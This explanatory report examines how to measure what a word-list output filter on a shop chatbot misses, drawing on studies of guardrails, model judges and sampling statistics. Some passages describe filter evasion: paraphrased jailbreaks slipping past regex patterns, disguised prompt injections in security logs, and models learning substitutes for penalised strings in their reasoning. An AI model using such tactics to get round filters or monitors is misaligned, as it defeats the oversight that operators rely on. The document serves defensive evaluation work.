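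There is more evidence on whether models can obey the rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a test in which models had to write without a given letter. This is usually harder than avoiding a word, because a common letter appears in many words. The researchers sorted the failures by cause and counted a failure as genuine if the model tried to follow the rule but broke it in its actual answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 235 genuine failures, Claude 4.6 Opus had 156 and Claude 4.7 Opus had 72. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 50 and its GPT-5.5 had 8, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had 566. These are counts, so they rank the models only if each one faced a similar set of tests, but they suggest that newer models are better at following such a rule.

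Some failures happened because the model talked about the rule. In 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, it declined the task and used the forbidden letter while explaining why. The same thing can happen with word lists. If a customer asks about a refund and the chatbot answers "I'm not allowed to use the word 'refund'", a list with that word would flag the answer even though it doesn't promise a refund.

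Models also break the rule more often when the forbidden word is the obvious one to use. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested this with 2,500 prompts and 40,000 answers. The instructions were of the type "Please do not use the word Paris in your answer", and models often wrote the word anyway. The average probability of breaking the rule followed a logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bx)}},$$

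where $x$ measures how strongly the prompt calls for the word, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

When a model uses a listed word despite being told to avoid it, the list catches the word, which helps the list's owner. The shop can't rely on this, though. A model answering a question about the French capital has no ordinary alternative to the name "Paris", but it can easily promise to return someone's money without using the word "refund".

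### A chatbot told not to be poetic

In Taboo, the model has a meaning to convey and a reason to look for other words. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe a case closer to the shop owner's instruction, where the developers wanted to remove both the words and what they expressed. They built Lita, a companion chatbot running on an 80-billion-parameter open-weight model, which chatted in Japanese with nine of their colleagues for about a month. Most of their study concerns Lita's memory, but they also checked its style.

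During the pilot, Lita's messages were too poetic. The developers first added a one-line instruction against this, then replaced it with worked examples and a list of banned expressions. The final instructions named nine expressions. The same model also wrote notes about Lita's character, but the prompt for these notes did not include the ban. Users didn't see the notes in the chat. Ikeda and Ishikawa compared the notes with Lita's messages and counted words about sounds and other sensations that the ban did not name.

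| Text | Share containing a banned expression | Unlisted sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies, with the ban | 1.1% | 5.35 |
| Messages Lita sent first, with the ban | 0.9% | 5.46 |
| Notes about Lita, without the ban | 17.4% | 10.62 |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 2.50 |

The banned expressions were rare wherever the ban applied, but Lita still used sensory words about twice as often as the users did. The difference was clearest for words related to sound, which appeared in 18.2% of the messages that Lita sent first and in 3.5% of the users' messages. One user complained of Lita's "strong fixation on sound". A filter for the nine expressions would have matched almost nothing, although the style that prompted the ban was still noticeable.

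The notes and the chat messages are different kinds of text, so the difference between 17.4% and about 1% isn't a measured fall. Notes about a character's inner life may be more poetic anyway. But more poetic text would probably contain more of both vocabularies, and the unlisted sensory words were only about twice as common in the notes as in the messages. The banned expressions were 9 to 15 times as common for the same amount of text. This suggests that naming the banned expressions had a strong effect of its own, and that the effect was much weaker on related words.

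The instruction also worked less well for punctuation. It banned the ellipsis, but 13% of Lita's replies still contained one. The study covers one model with one set of instructions, and it contains no violations of the kind the shop worries about, because a poetic tone isn't a commitment. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude only that a model can satisfy a word list without changing its register, the general style and tone of its language.

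Skaf and colleagues (2025) found that models penalised during training for writing particular strings in their reasoning can learn to use substitutes.

### People and programs that try to get past a filter

Pressure can also come from someone who wants the forbidden output. In 2019 Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook, in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked paid workers to write offensive messages that a trained classifier would label as safe. These workers used less profanity than others who wrote offensive messages without trying to fool the classifier. The filter was not a word list, and people wrote the messages, so the experiment applies to a chatbot's output only by analogy. But it shows that people readily drop swear words that would get an insult flagged.

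A language model can do this rewording. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a filter of eight regular expressions that screened requests to a chatbot. The patterns looked for stock phrases from jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its rules, and from attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions. Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of 60 requests and told it to keep the intent but avoid the trigger words.

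Of the 300 paraphrases, 140 belonged to the two kinds of attack that the patterns were meant to catch. The table also includes a smaller set of requests that Maiorano used in an earlier part of the study.

| Requests | Jailbreaks blocked | Attempts to extract instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Small first set | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Larger set, original wording | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Larger set, paraphrased | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

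Paraphrasing lowered the block rates by 15 and 25 percentage points. The block rate fell much more between the first set of original requests and the second, though nobody had reworded either set to avoid the filter. The first set consisted largely of well-known attacks whose stock phrases the patterns covered. The filter missed at least three quarters of the attacks in a broader collection, but someone who tested it only on the first set would have concluded that it worked perfectly.

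The size of the drop from paraphrasing is uncertain. With so few originals, the true block rate for jailbreaks in their original wording could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Maiorano's tests find both drops statistically significant, but they overstate the evidence by treating the five paraphrases of each request as independent. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept the original intent. If some had become harmless, the filter should have let them through. A large drop was also to be expected because Gemini had instructions to avoid the trigger words.

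The figures in the table come from a small program that imitated a chatbot without using a language model. Maiorano also sent the larger set and its paraphrases to a version with Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same patterns, and the block rates were identical. The test counted only standard refusal messages and error codes, so it doesn't show whether the paraphrased attacks that got through would have worked. The result also concerns users' requests, while an output filter checks the model's answers. A user can reword a request as often as necessary but can control the answer's wording only indirectly.

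A list's overall coverage is an average over all kinds of violation, so it can hide how poorly the list catches violations when the model is asked to avoid certain words. Suppose the shop's list catches 50% of ordinary refund promises but only 5% of those that customers obtain by making such a request. If one promise in ten is obtained this way, overall coverage is 45.5%. The owner would barely notice the difference from 50%, but customers who made the request would get their promise past the list 19 times out of 20.

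## Can a classifier that reads for meaning catch what the list misses?

A classifier can check what an answer means, regardless of the words it contains. It catches many violations that a word list can't, but it also makes mistakes, and these are harder to trace than mistakes caused by a badly chosen pattern in a list.

### Three ways to check meaning

One method uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The shop's owner writes a few dozen typical promises, and a program compares the embedding of each answer with theirs. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

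$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the embeddings $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ point in the same direction. The program blocks any answer whose similarity to one of the sample promises is above a threshold.

The similarity threshold is hard to choose. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a similarity of 0.9 to find near-duplicates in a collection of texts, so a filter set that high might match little more than copies of the samples. A lower threshold would probably catch "Your money will be back by Friday", but it might also block "We cannot guarantee a refund", which has the same subject as a promise of a refund and many of the same words.

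A trained classifier like Perspective learns from labelled examples how to score each answer, and the program blocks answers that score above a threshold. Ready-made classifiers for chatbots, often called guardrails, cover general harms such as violence and privacy violations. They don't cover promises of unapproved refunds, so the shop would have to label its own examples. If few of those examples were refusals to give a refund, the classifier could learn to treat any mention of a refund as a violation, which would make it little better than a list containing the word "refund".

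The third method gives a general language model a written rule, such as "Flag the answer if a reasonable customer would take it as a promise of a refund". This needs no training examples, and the model can read the customer's question too. But the results depend on the model and the wording of the instruction. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tried three instructions on 1,400 harmful and harmless requests. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a short question about harm and 86.1% of the time with a longer one about usage policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer question, scoring 84.5% compared with 74.5% for the short one.

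The table shows how each method would probably handle some of the shop's answers, based on how the methods work rather than on test results.

| Output | Embeddings | Trained classifier | Model with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your money will be back by Friday." | Probably flagged | Probably flagged | Flagged |
| "By Friday your bank balance will look as if you had never bought the shoes." | Uncertain | Uncertain, unless the training examples include descriptions | Probably flagged |
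| "Yes, by Friday." (after "Will I get my money back?") | Missed without the question | Missed without the question | Flagged if the model sees the question |
| "You will get your r.e.f.u.n.d today." | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably flagged |
| "We cannot guarantee a refund." | Possible false alarm | Passed if the training examples include refusals | Probably passed |

### Refusal phrases and model judges

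Many early jailbreak studies used a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", to decide whether a jailbreak had worked. They counted a response as a success if it contained none of the phrases. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared such a list with five models that read for meaning, testing them all on 300 responses. Three experts labelled 200 of these, with about 95% agreement, and the other 100 were harmless examples from an existing test.

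| Check | Agreement with the labels | Harmless responses counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The list did badly mainly because it counted many harmless responses as jailbreaks. The percentages imply that 190 of the 300 responses were harmless and that the list got 122 of them wrong. Up to 100 of these errors may come from the added examples. A helpful answer to an innocent question wouldn't normally contain a refusal, so the 56.0% makes paraphrased refusals seem to defeat the list more often than they did. But at least 22 of the errors must come from the other responses.

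The first Llama Guard missed 61% of the jailbreaks even though it read for meaning. All of these models are now old, but newer small models can also do worse than a list. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, asked three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters whether responses complied with harmful requests, and compared their verdicts with human labels. On responses from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the models' average error was 0.389 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a list of refusal phrases had an error of 0.297. The models did better than the list on a second collection, with errors between 0.165 and 0.191 compared with 0.556.

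Those lower errors are less impressive than they look, because only 21% of the responses in the second collection were successful jailbreaks. A model that nearly always answers "no" will have a low error on such a collection. A better measure here is the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are violations:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

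By this measure, the models ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 on the second collection, and the list scored 0.43.

Davis and colleagues got better results by giving a model only the response and asking it to reconstruct the request. The model then compared its reconstruction, alongside similar decoys, with the real request. This reduced the average error to 0.224 on HarmBench and 0.147 on the second collection, but it missed many harmful answers that revealed too little about the request. A reply like "Yes, by Friday", for example, could answer almost any request.

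Larger models with more detailed procedures do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators on two human-labeled collections of responses. Five ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model, so their differences in accuracy came mostly from their procedures. The most accurate, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in one collection and 95.2% of 330 in the other.

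The second collection is the harder test because it contains no refusals. Only 73 of its 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so an evaluator that labelled every response a failed jailbreak would have been right 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that JADES caught 67 of the 73 and wrongly flagged 10 others. An evaluator using the judging instructions from Chao and colleagues, which ask for a single verdict, caught 55 and wrongly flagged 30. JADES's developers created the first collection, but JADES also did best on the second, which came from a competing evaluator's developers.

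### Which harms current checks catch

Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems, each either a trained guardrail or a general language model given an instruction. They tested 23 of these on 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones. The best systems of each type performed about equally well. Qwen3Guard, a trained guardrail with 8 billion parameters, caught 95.8% of the harmful answers and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%, and neither flagged any harmless answers. OpenAI's moderation service caught 69.9%, and the small guardrail ShieldGemma caught 18.0%.

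| Kind of harm | Average of 23 systems | Qwen3Guard | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 71.5% | 84.0% | 82.6% |
| Harmful manipulation | 77.9% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Sexual content | 85.6% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Self-harm | 86.4% | 91.0% | 95.2% |
| Privacy | 88.8% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 89.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Illegal activities | 90.8% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Harm to minors | 92.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
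| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 93.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Physical harm | 95.3% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The weakest results were for manipulation and for "integrity and quality", a category that includes advice on stealing a colleague's ideas. In both, the harm often lies in the purpose of ordinary advice, whereas an answer about making a weapon has an obviously dangerous subject. A promise of a refund is closer to these two categories, because a chatbot can make it entirely in ordinary words. A single average can also hide a serious weakness. OpenAI's service caught 93% of the answers about physical harm but only 32% of the manipulative ones.

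The results cover only clear cases, because an uncensored model wrote the answers in response to requests that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless. The harmless answers therefore don't show how often a system would block a borderline answer, such as a polite refusal of a refund. There are also only 300 of them, so a system that flagged none could still wrongly flag up to 1.3% of harmless answers in general, which would be about 13 of the shop's 988.

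The study also has some indirect evidence about paraphrases. After an early run, Waibl and colleagues had a model reword 380 of their 1,100 harmful requests. One system's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, and no other system's rate changed much. By contrast, Maiorano's patterns blocked a much smaller share of jailbreaks after rewording. The results aren't fully comparable, because only Maiorano told the model to avoid particular words. Both also concern requests, so they apply to a chatbot's answers only by analogy. Still, they fit the expectation that rewording matters less to a check that reads for meaning.

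### What guardrails flag after the filters have finished

A guardrail can be run on text that has already passed a word list, but the number of sentences it flags isn't the number the list missed. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) show why in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, with an audit of filters for training data. They collected sentences from web pages that mentioned people's gender or origin, and ran four filters on them. Two were word lists (a version of Hatebase and the list that the makers of C4 used), and two were trained classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The researchers then ran three guardrails on the 257,210 sentences that the four filters passed.

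Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences, or 1.5% to 4.2%. Many of the flags were for harms that the filters were never meant to catch. Intellectual property and privacy made up 69% of Llama Guard 3's flags. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime, politically sensitive topics and sexual content. The third guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or the way they represented people. These are the most likely to be real misses, since three of the four filters look for hateful or toxic language, but they are only 1.1% of the sentences.

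Many of the flags may also be wrong. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the audit and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. That figure isn't the error rate for the 257,210 sentences, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. The students were also judging whether a text should stay in a training collection, and someone might keep a text there that they wouldn't want a chatbot to write.

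Guardrails can share a word list's biases. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. Replacing a list with a guardrail therefore doesn't necessarily protect minorities from false alarms.

### Judges make mistakes too

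A model judge can make many errors even after its developers have worked hard on it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) used several models together to judge responses to jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, this judge passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The researchers chose it as the best of the combinations they tried and tuned it to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to produce more false alarms. With these error rates, a check on the shop's chatbot would catch about 10 of the 12 promises in 1,000 answers but also block about 374 harmless answers.

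Responses to jailbreaks are unusually hard to judge, because some are in code or take the form of a story. The benchmark's results suggest that the judge raised far fewer false alarms on other responses. If it had flagged 37.9% of all the safe responses in the benchmark and a larger share of the hazardous ones, more than 37.9% of all responses would have counted as unsafe. The reported figures were only 18.65% with jailbreaks and 11.08% without. A judge's error rates on one collection can therefore be poor estimates of its error rates on another, even within the same project.

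Specialist subjects are another weakness. Choi and colleagues tested guardrails on texts about finance, medicine and law, including requests that look harmful only to someone who knows the field. One was for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. The table gives F1 scores for answers, as percentages.

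| Check | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 0.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| WildGuard | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| ExpGuard | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

A score of zero means a service caught none of the harmful answers. This is partly because Perspective is designed to find toxic language, and a politely worded plan for fraud contains none. But a bank that relied on such a service to stop bad financial advice would have almost no protection. The guardrails based on language models did much better, although WildGuard was noticeably weaker in medicine. F1 combines misses and false alarms in one number, so the table doesn't show how many harmful answers each system would catch at a given rate of false alarms.

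ExpGuard, the researchers' own guardrail, had an advantage because it was trained on texts made in much the same way as the test. Surprisingly, training it without the specialist texts lowered its overall score on answers only from 92.7 to 92.0, still well above WildGuard's 77.4. Its score on requests fell more, from 93.3 to 85.3.

### Why keep a list as a first layer?

A word list is fast, easy to audit, and gives the same result every time. A model can give a different verdict when someone repeats the check, or none at all. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about 7% of the answers. The list's speed advantage matters less than it once did, since Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per answer. But GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds, which a customer might notice.

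Lists are also good at catching disguised spellings. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that reads a company's security logs, where attackers may have hidden instructions for it. Their 200 hostile inputs included 50 with one of four disguises: look-alike letters from another alphabet, invisible characters, Base64 encoding, and fake labels that present text as a system message. A small program that normalised the text and matched patterns caught all 50, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless log lines. The researchers had built it to reverse these disguises, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle new ones. The program also filtered the model's input, so it is only an analogy for a filter on output.

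The researchers' main defence used a language model to check both the input and the output. It caught 94.5% of the hostile inputs, but the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on their single computer. Putting the pattern matcher in front raised the share caught to 95.0% but hardly changed the median time, because most inputs were harmless and still had to go through every later check.

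Koutidis and colleagues also tried a faster arrangement, in which a small language model read each input first and sent only the suspicious ones to the full defence. This cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58.0% of the hostile inputs. A weak first layer can safely block text, but it shouldn't exempt text from further checks, so every answer that passes the shop's list should still go to the second check.

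If a list catches a share $c$ of the violations, and a second check catches a share $m$ of those that remain, their combined coverage is

$$c + (1-c)\,m.$$

The shop's list catches six of the 12 promises. If the second check catches five of the other six, together they catch 11 of the 12, or 92%. But $m$ may be lower than the second check's coverage on its own, because the list has already removed the most plainly worded promises. Suppose the second check would catch 10 of the 12 by itself, including all six that the list catches. The two together catch only 10, so the list adds nothing to coverage, although it saves time on the answers it blocks.

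The owner can instead use the second check to reduce false alarms, by having it read each answer the list flags and release the harmless ones. It could then release "We cannot guarantee a refund", but any promise it misclassified as harmless would also reach the customer. The second check doesn't see promises the list missed, so coverage can only stay the same or fall.

### Choosing a reference judge

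A classifier can be good enough to guard a chatbot and still be a poor standard for measuring what a word list misses, because its mistakes affect that measurement.

The judge needs a written rule that different readers would apply in much the same way. Maple and colleagues separate the description of a response from the verdict. A reader scores the response from 0 to 2 on how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, then from 0 to 2 on how much practical help it gives. Under most of the benchmark's categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. The shop could ask whether an answer says money will be returned, and whether it refers to this customer's order or only to the general policy. If the owner later changes what counts as a violation, nobody has to reread the answers.

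Nine people applied the benchmark's rule to 40 responses. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the separate scores. They often reached the same verdict for different reasons, so the owner should measure agreement on the verdict and check the separate scores to find unclear parts of the rule.

The judge should also read the whole conversation but assess only the chatbot's answer. Without the conversation, it will pass "Yes, by Friday" because it can't see the question being answered. It might also blame the chatbot for a promise that only the customer mentioned if it assesses the customer's messages too. If an answer is in another language or a simple code, the judge should assess what the customer would understand after translating or decoding it.

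People then need to check the judge on a random sample of the chatbot's own answers, without knowing which ones the list flagged. At least two people should read some of the same answers, to show how often they disagree about applying the rule. Maple and colleagues had 859 human-labelled responses, but only one person read each response after the first 40, which they acknowledge limits how accurately they can assess their judge. The owner also needs the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates and correct results for its mistakes.

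Finally, the judge must be independent of the filter it helps to measure. If the owner uses a guardrail to judge itself, its coverage will appear to be 100%, however many promises it misses. Related models can cause a milder form of this problem. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, the system whose detection rate fell from 97% to 94% was a Mistral model, and another Mistral model had written the requests. The researchers think the system had benefited from patterns in the other model's writing, which is why they had those requests reworded.

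A word list and a language model have less in common, but a judge that relies on obvious words will still miss many of the same paraphrases as the list. Suppose it recognises all six promises that the shop's list catches but only two of the six that the list misses. The owner would then count eight promises and calculate the list's coverage as 75%, when it is 50%.

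## How can the missed share be estimated from ordinary outputs?

The shop's owner can read every flagged answer because there are few. Suppose the chatbot writes 100,000 answers, the list flags 600, and 480 of those promise a refund. The list's precision is 480/600, or 80%.

But precision does not measure coverage. The list would flag the same answers whether it missed 20 promises (96% coverage) or 4,320 (10% coverage). That is why the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had little reason to doubt their searches. To estimate coverage, someone has to read answers the list did not flag.

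### Sampling what the list let through

Reading all 99,400 unflagged answers at ten seconds each would take about 276 hours, but reading a random sample of 3,000 would take a little over eight. Lawyers call this kind of check an elusion test. After searching a company's files for documents that the other side in a lawsuit is entitled to see, they read a random sample of the files the search did not return and calculate what share is relevant. This share, the elusion rate, is the same measure as the slip-through rate.

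Suppose the sample of 3,000 contains 12 promises, a slip-through rate of 0.4%. If the rate is the same in all 99,400 unflagged answers, about 398 of them promise a refund. That makes 878 promises in total, of which the list caught 480, or 55%. In general, if the list flags $F$ violations and leaves $U$ outputs unflagged, and a random sample of $n$ unflagged outputs contains $x$ violations, the estimated coverage is

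$$\hat{c} = \frac{F}{F + Ux/n}.$$

The sample has to come from what the model wrote before any filter changed it. If the program retries after a match, the owner should save the first drafts and sample from those, because the answers customers see include replacements for flagged drafts. If the program bans tokens while the model writes, the list never flags anything, so the owner would have to generate some answers without the ban and run the list over them.

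The reader's mistakes matter a lot because promises are so rare. Someone who wrongly marks two harmless answers in every 1,000 adds six false promises to the 12 real ones. A second person can catch most of these mistakes by rereading only the answers that the first one marked. Mixing in some answers that the list flagged also helps, since readers who know that every answer has passed the list may expect to find nothing.

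### How uncertain the estimate is

Another random sample of 3,000 would probably not contain exactly 12 promises. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.21% to 0.70% for the slip-through rate, or about 206 to 694 missed promises. With these counts, the formula gives a coverage of 41% to 70%. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015) recommends the same calculation for legal searches.

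The width of the interval depends mainly on how many violations the sample contains. With $x$ violations, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimated rate, or 29% of it when $x$ is 12. The owner needs four times as many labels to halve the error.

| Unflagged answers read | Promises found | Estimated coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 3 | 55% | 29–85% |
| 3,000 | 12 | 55% | 41–70% |
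| 12,000 | 48 | 55% | 48–62% |

Reading even a small sample can be useful. Finding three promises in 750 answers would be enough to reject a supplier's claim that the list catches nine promises in ten.

If the sample contains no promises, the estimated coverage is 100%, but the list may still have missed some. When a share $p$ of the unflagged answers are promises, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. It falls to 5% when $p$ is about $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has yet had a disastrous complication. They describe it as a good approximation for samples of more than 30.

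For 3,000 answers, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.1%, or about 99 missed promises. An owner who found no promises in the sample could conclude only that the list's coverage was at least 480/579, or 83%. To show that coverage was at least 95%, the owner would have to read about 11,800 unflagged answers without finding a promise.

### A low slip-through rate in court

American courts have dealt with elusion tests of keyword searches, which resemble word lists more closely than most legal search tools do. In *City of Rockford*, a 2018 case described in e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, a judge required such a test even though the parties had agreed to search by keyword.

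A later case shows that coverage can be poor even when the slip-through rate is tiny. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent lawsuit, Favro had to decide whether Deal Genius should search its emails again. Its earlier searches had left 590,706 documents behind. Deal Genius read a random sample of 2,397 of these and found two relevant ones, a slip-through rate of 0.08%.

At that rate, the searches would have missed about 490 documents, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,780. Favro applied the rate to a later, larger count of the documents and got about 530. Ten days before it reported the test, Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents from these searches. If the searches found nothing else, their coverage was about 10%. The true figure may be higher because the company had also produced documents earlier in the case.

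At O2COOL's request, Deal Genius then ran one more query, which retrieved 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. A random sample of 2,397 documents from 590,706 has an 89% chance of containing none of any particular 28, so this result was to be expected and doesn't call the test's reliability into question, as Favro thought it did. The test had already suggested that hundreds of relevant documents were missing, and the new query found a few of them.

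Favro had stronger grounds for ordering Deal Genius to review the results of another query. Favro cites a warning by the search experts Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack that a low elusion rate can be misleading.

Deal Genius's sample size follows a custom among lawyers. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". An error of two points would be far too large for a rare violation. If the shop's slip-through rate were 2.4% instead of 0.4%, the list would have missed nearly 2,400 promises and its coverage would be 17%. The margin is narrower when violations are rare, about a quarter of a point at 0.4%, but an owner should still choose the sample size based on how many violations the sample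 is likely to contain.

### Correcting a model judge's mistakes

A model could read all 99,400 unflagged answers at little cost, but its mistakes would distort the count. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of promises, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Many judges in published tests do worse. If 0.4% of the answers really are promises, the share that the judge flags is

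$$0.90 \times 0.4\% + 0.01 \times 99.6\% = 1.356\%.$$

Taking the flags at face value gives 1,348 missed promises and a coverage of 26%, less than half the true figure. Nearly three quarters of the flagged answers are harmless, because 1% of a very large number of harmless answers are wrongly flagged.

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. If $p$ is the share that the judge flags, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity, the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes, then the true share of violations is

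$$\hat{s} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.01356 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00356}{0.89} = 0.4\%.$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarms we would expect if every answer were harmless. Some answers are not harmless, so this subtracts slightly too many. The denominator corrects for that and for the promises the judge missed.

The owner has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

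$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s}) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{s})^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat{s}^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2},$$

where the judge has read $n$ answers, and people have labelled $m_0$ harmless answers and $m_1$ violations to measure its errors.

With 1,000 harmless answers and 100 promises, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points, almost as large as the 0.4% that the owner wants to measure. Nearly all of this error comes from the middle term, because a small error in the false alarm rate affects a huge number of harmless answers. Having the judge read more answers barely helps. The owner would need to label about 11,000 harmless answers to match the precision of a person who reads 3,000 random answers and counts the promises. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge is more reliable than human labels alone only for some combinations of error rates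 and true rate. Rare violations are hard to measure this way unless the judge almost never raises a false alarm.

The corrected rate can be negative. In a sample of 3,000 answers, the judge will flag about 41 on average. In about one sample in 20, it will flag 30 or fewer, and the formula then gives zero or less. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendations by language models, had only three labels for estimating its judge's specificity on one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

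*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so the paper treated any reported rate below 3.2% as zero. A judge with that error rate would be no use for detecting the shop's 0.4%.

The formula also cannot estimate how many defects a judge missed when the judge flagged nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that checked an automated agent's transactions with customers. In one batch, it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

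The judge must also have the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the answers it counts. If the owner measures a sensitivity of 90% using only promises that the list flagged, that figure may be much too high for the paraphrases that the list missed. If the judge detects only 45% of those paraphrases, the corrected slip-through rate will be about 0.2%, half the true rate.

An alternative is to rely on the human count and use the judge only to refine it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers a method of this kind called PPI++. It starts with $\bar{Y}$, the share of promises in the sample that people read, and adjusts it:

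$$\hat{s} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}}).$$

If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of all the unflagged answers, the sample probably has a higher proportion of promises than they do, so the formula lowers the estimate. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. With the best $\lambda$ for the shop, about 0.26, the method would shorten the confidence interval by about 12%. People still have to read a random sample of the unflagged answers, because Lee and colleagues point out that existing methods of this type can be biased when the labelled examples differ from the rest.

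### Reading the suspicious answers first

Very few of the answers in a simple random sample are promises, so the owner can label fewer answers by using a sensitive classifier to choose which ones to check. The judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would divide the unflagged answers into two groups, or strata.

| Stratum | Answers | Promises | Share that are promises |
|---|---|---|---|
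| Flagged by the judge | 1,348 | 358 | 26.6% |
| Not flagged by the judge | 98,052 | 40 | 0.04% |

The owner doesn't know how many promises each stratum contains, so a person reads a random sample from both. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ answers, and a sample of $n_h$ contains $x_h$ promises, the estimated number of missed promises is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

This estimate doesn't require the judge's error rates. The judge's mistakes put some answers in the wrong stratum, but they don't bias the estimate because a person counts the promises in both strata. A poor judge only makes the sampling less efficient.

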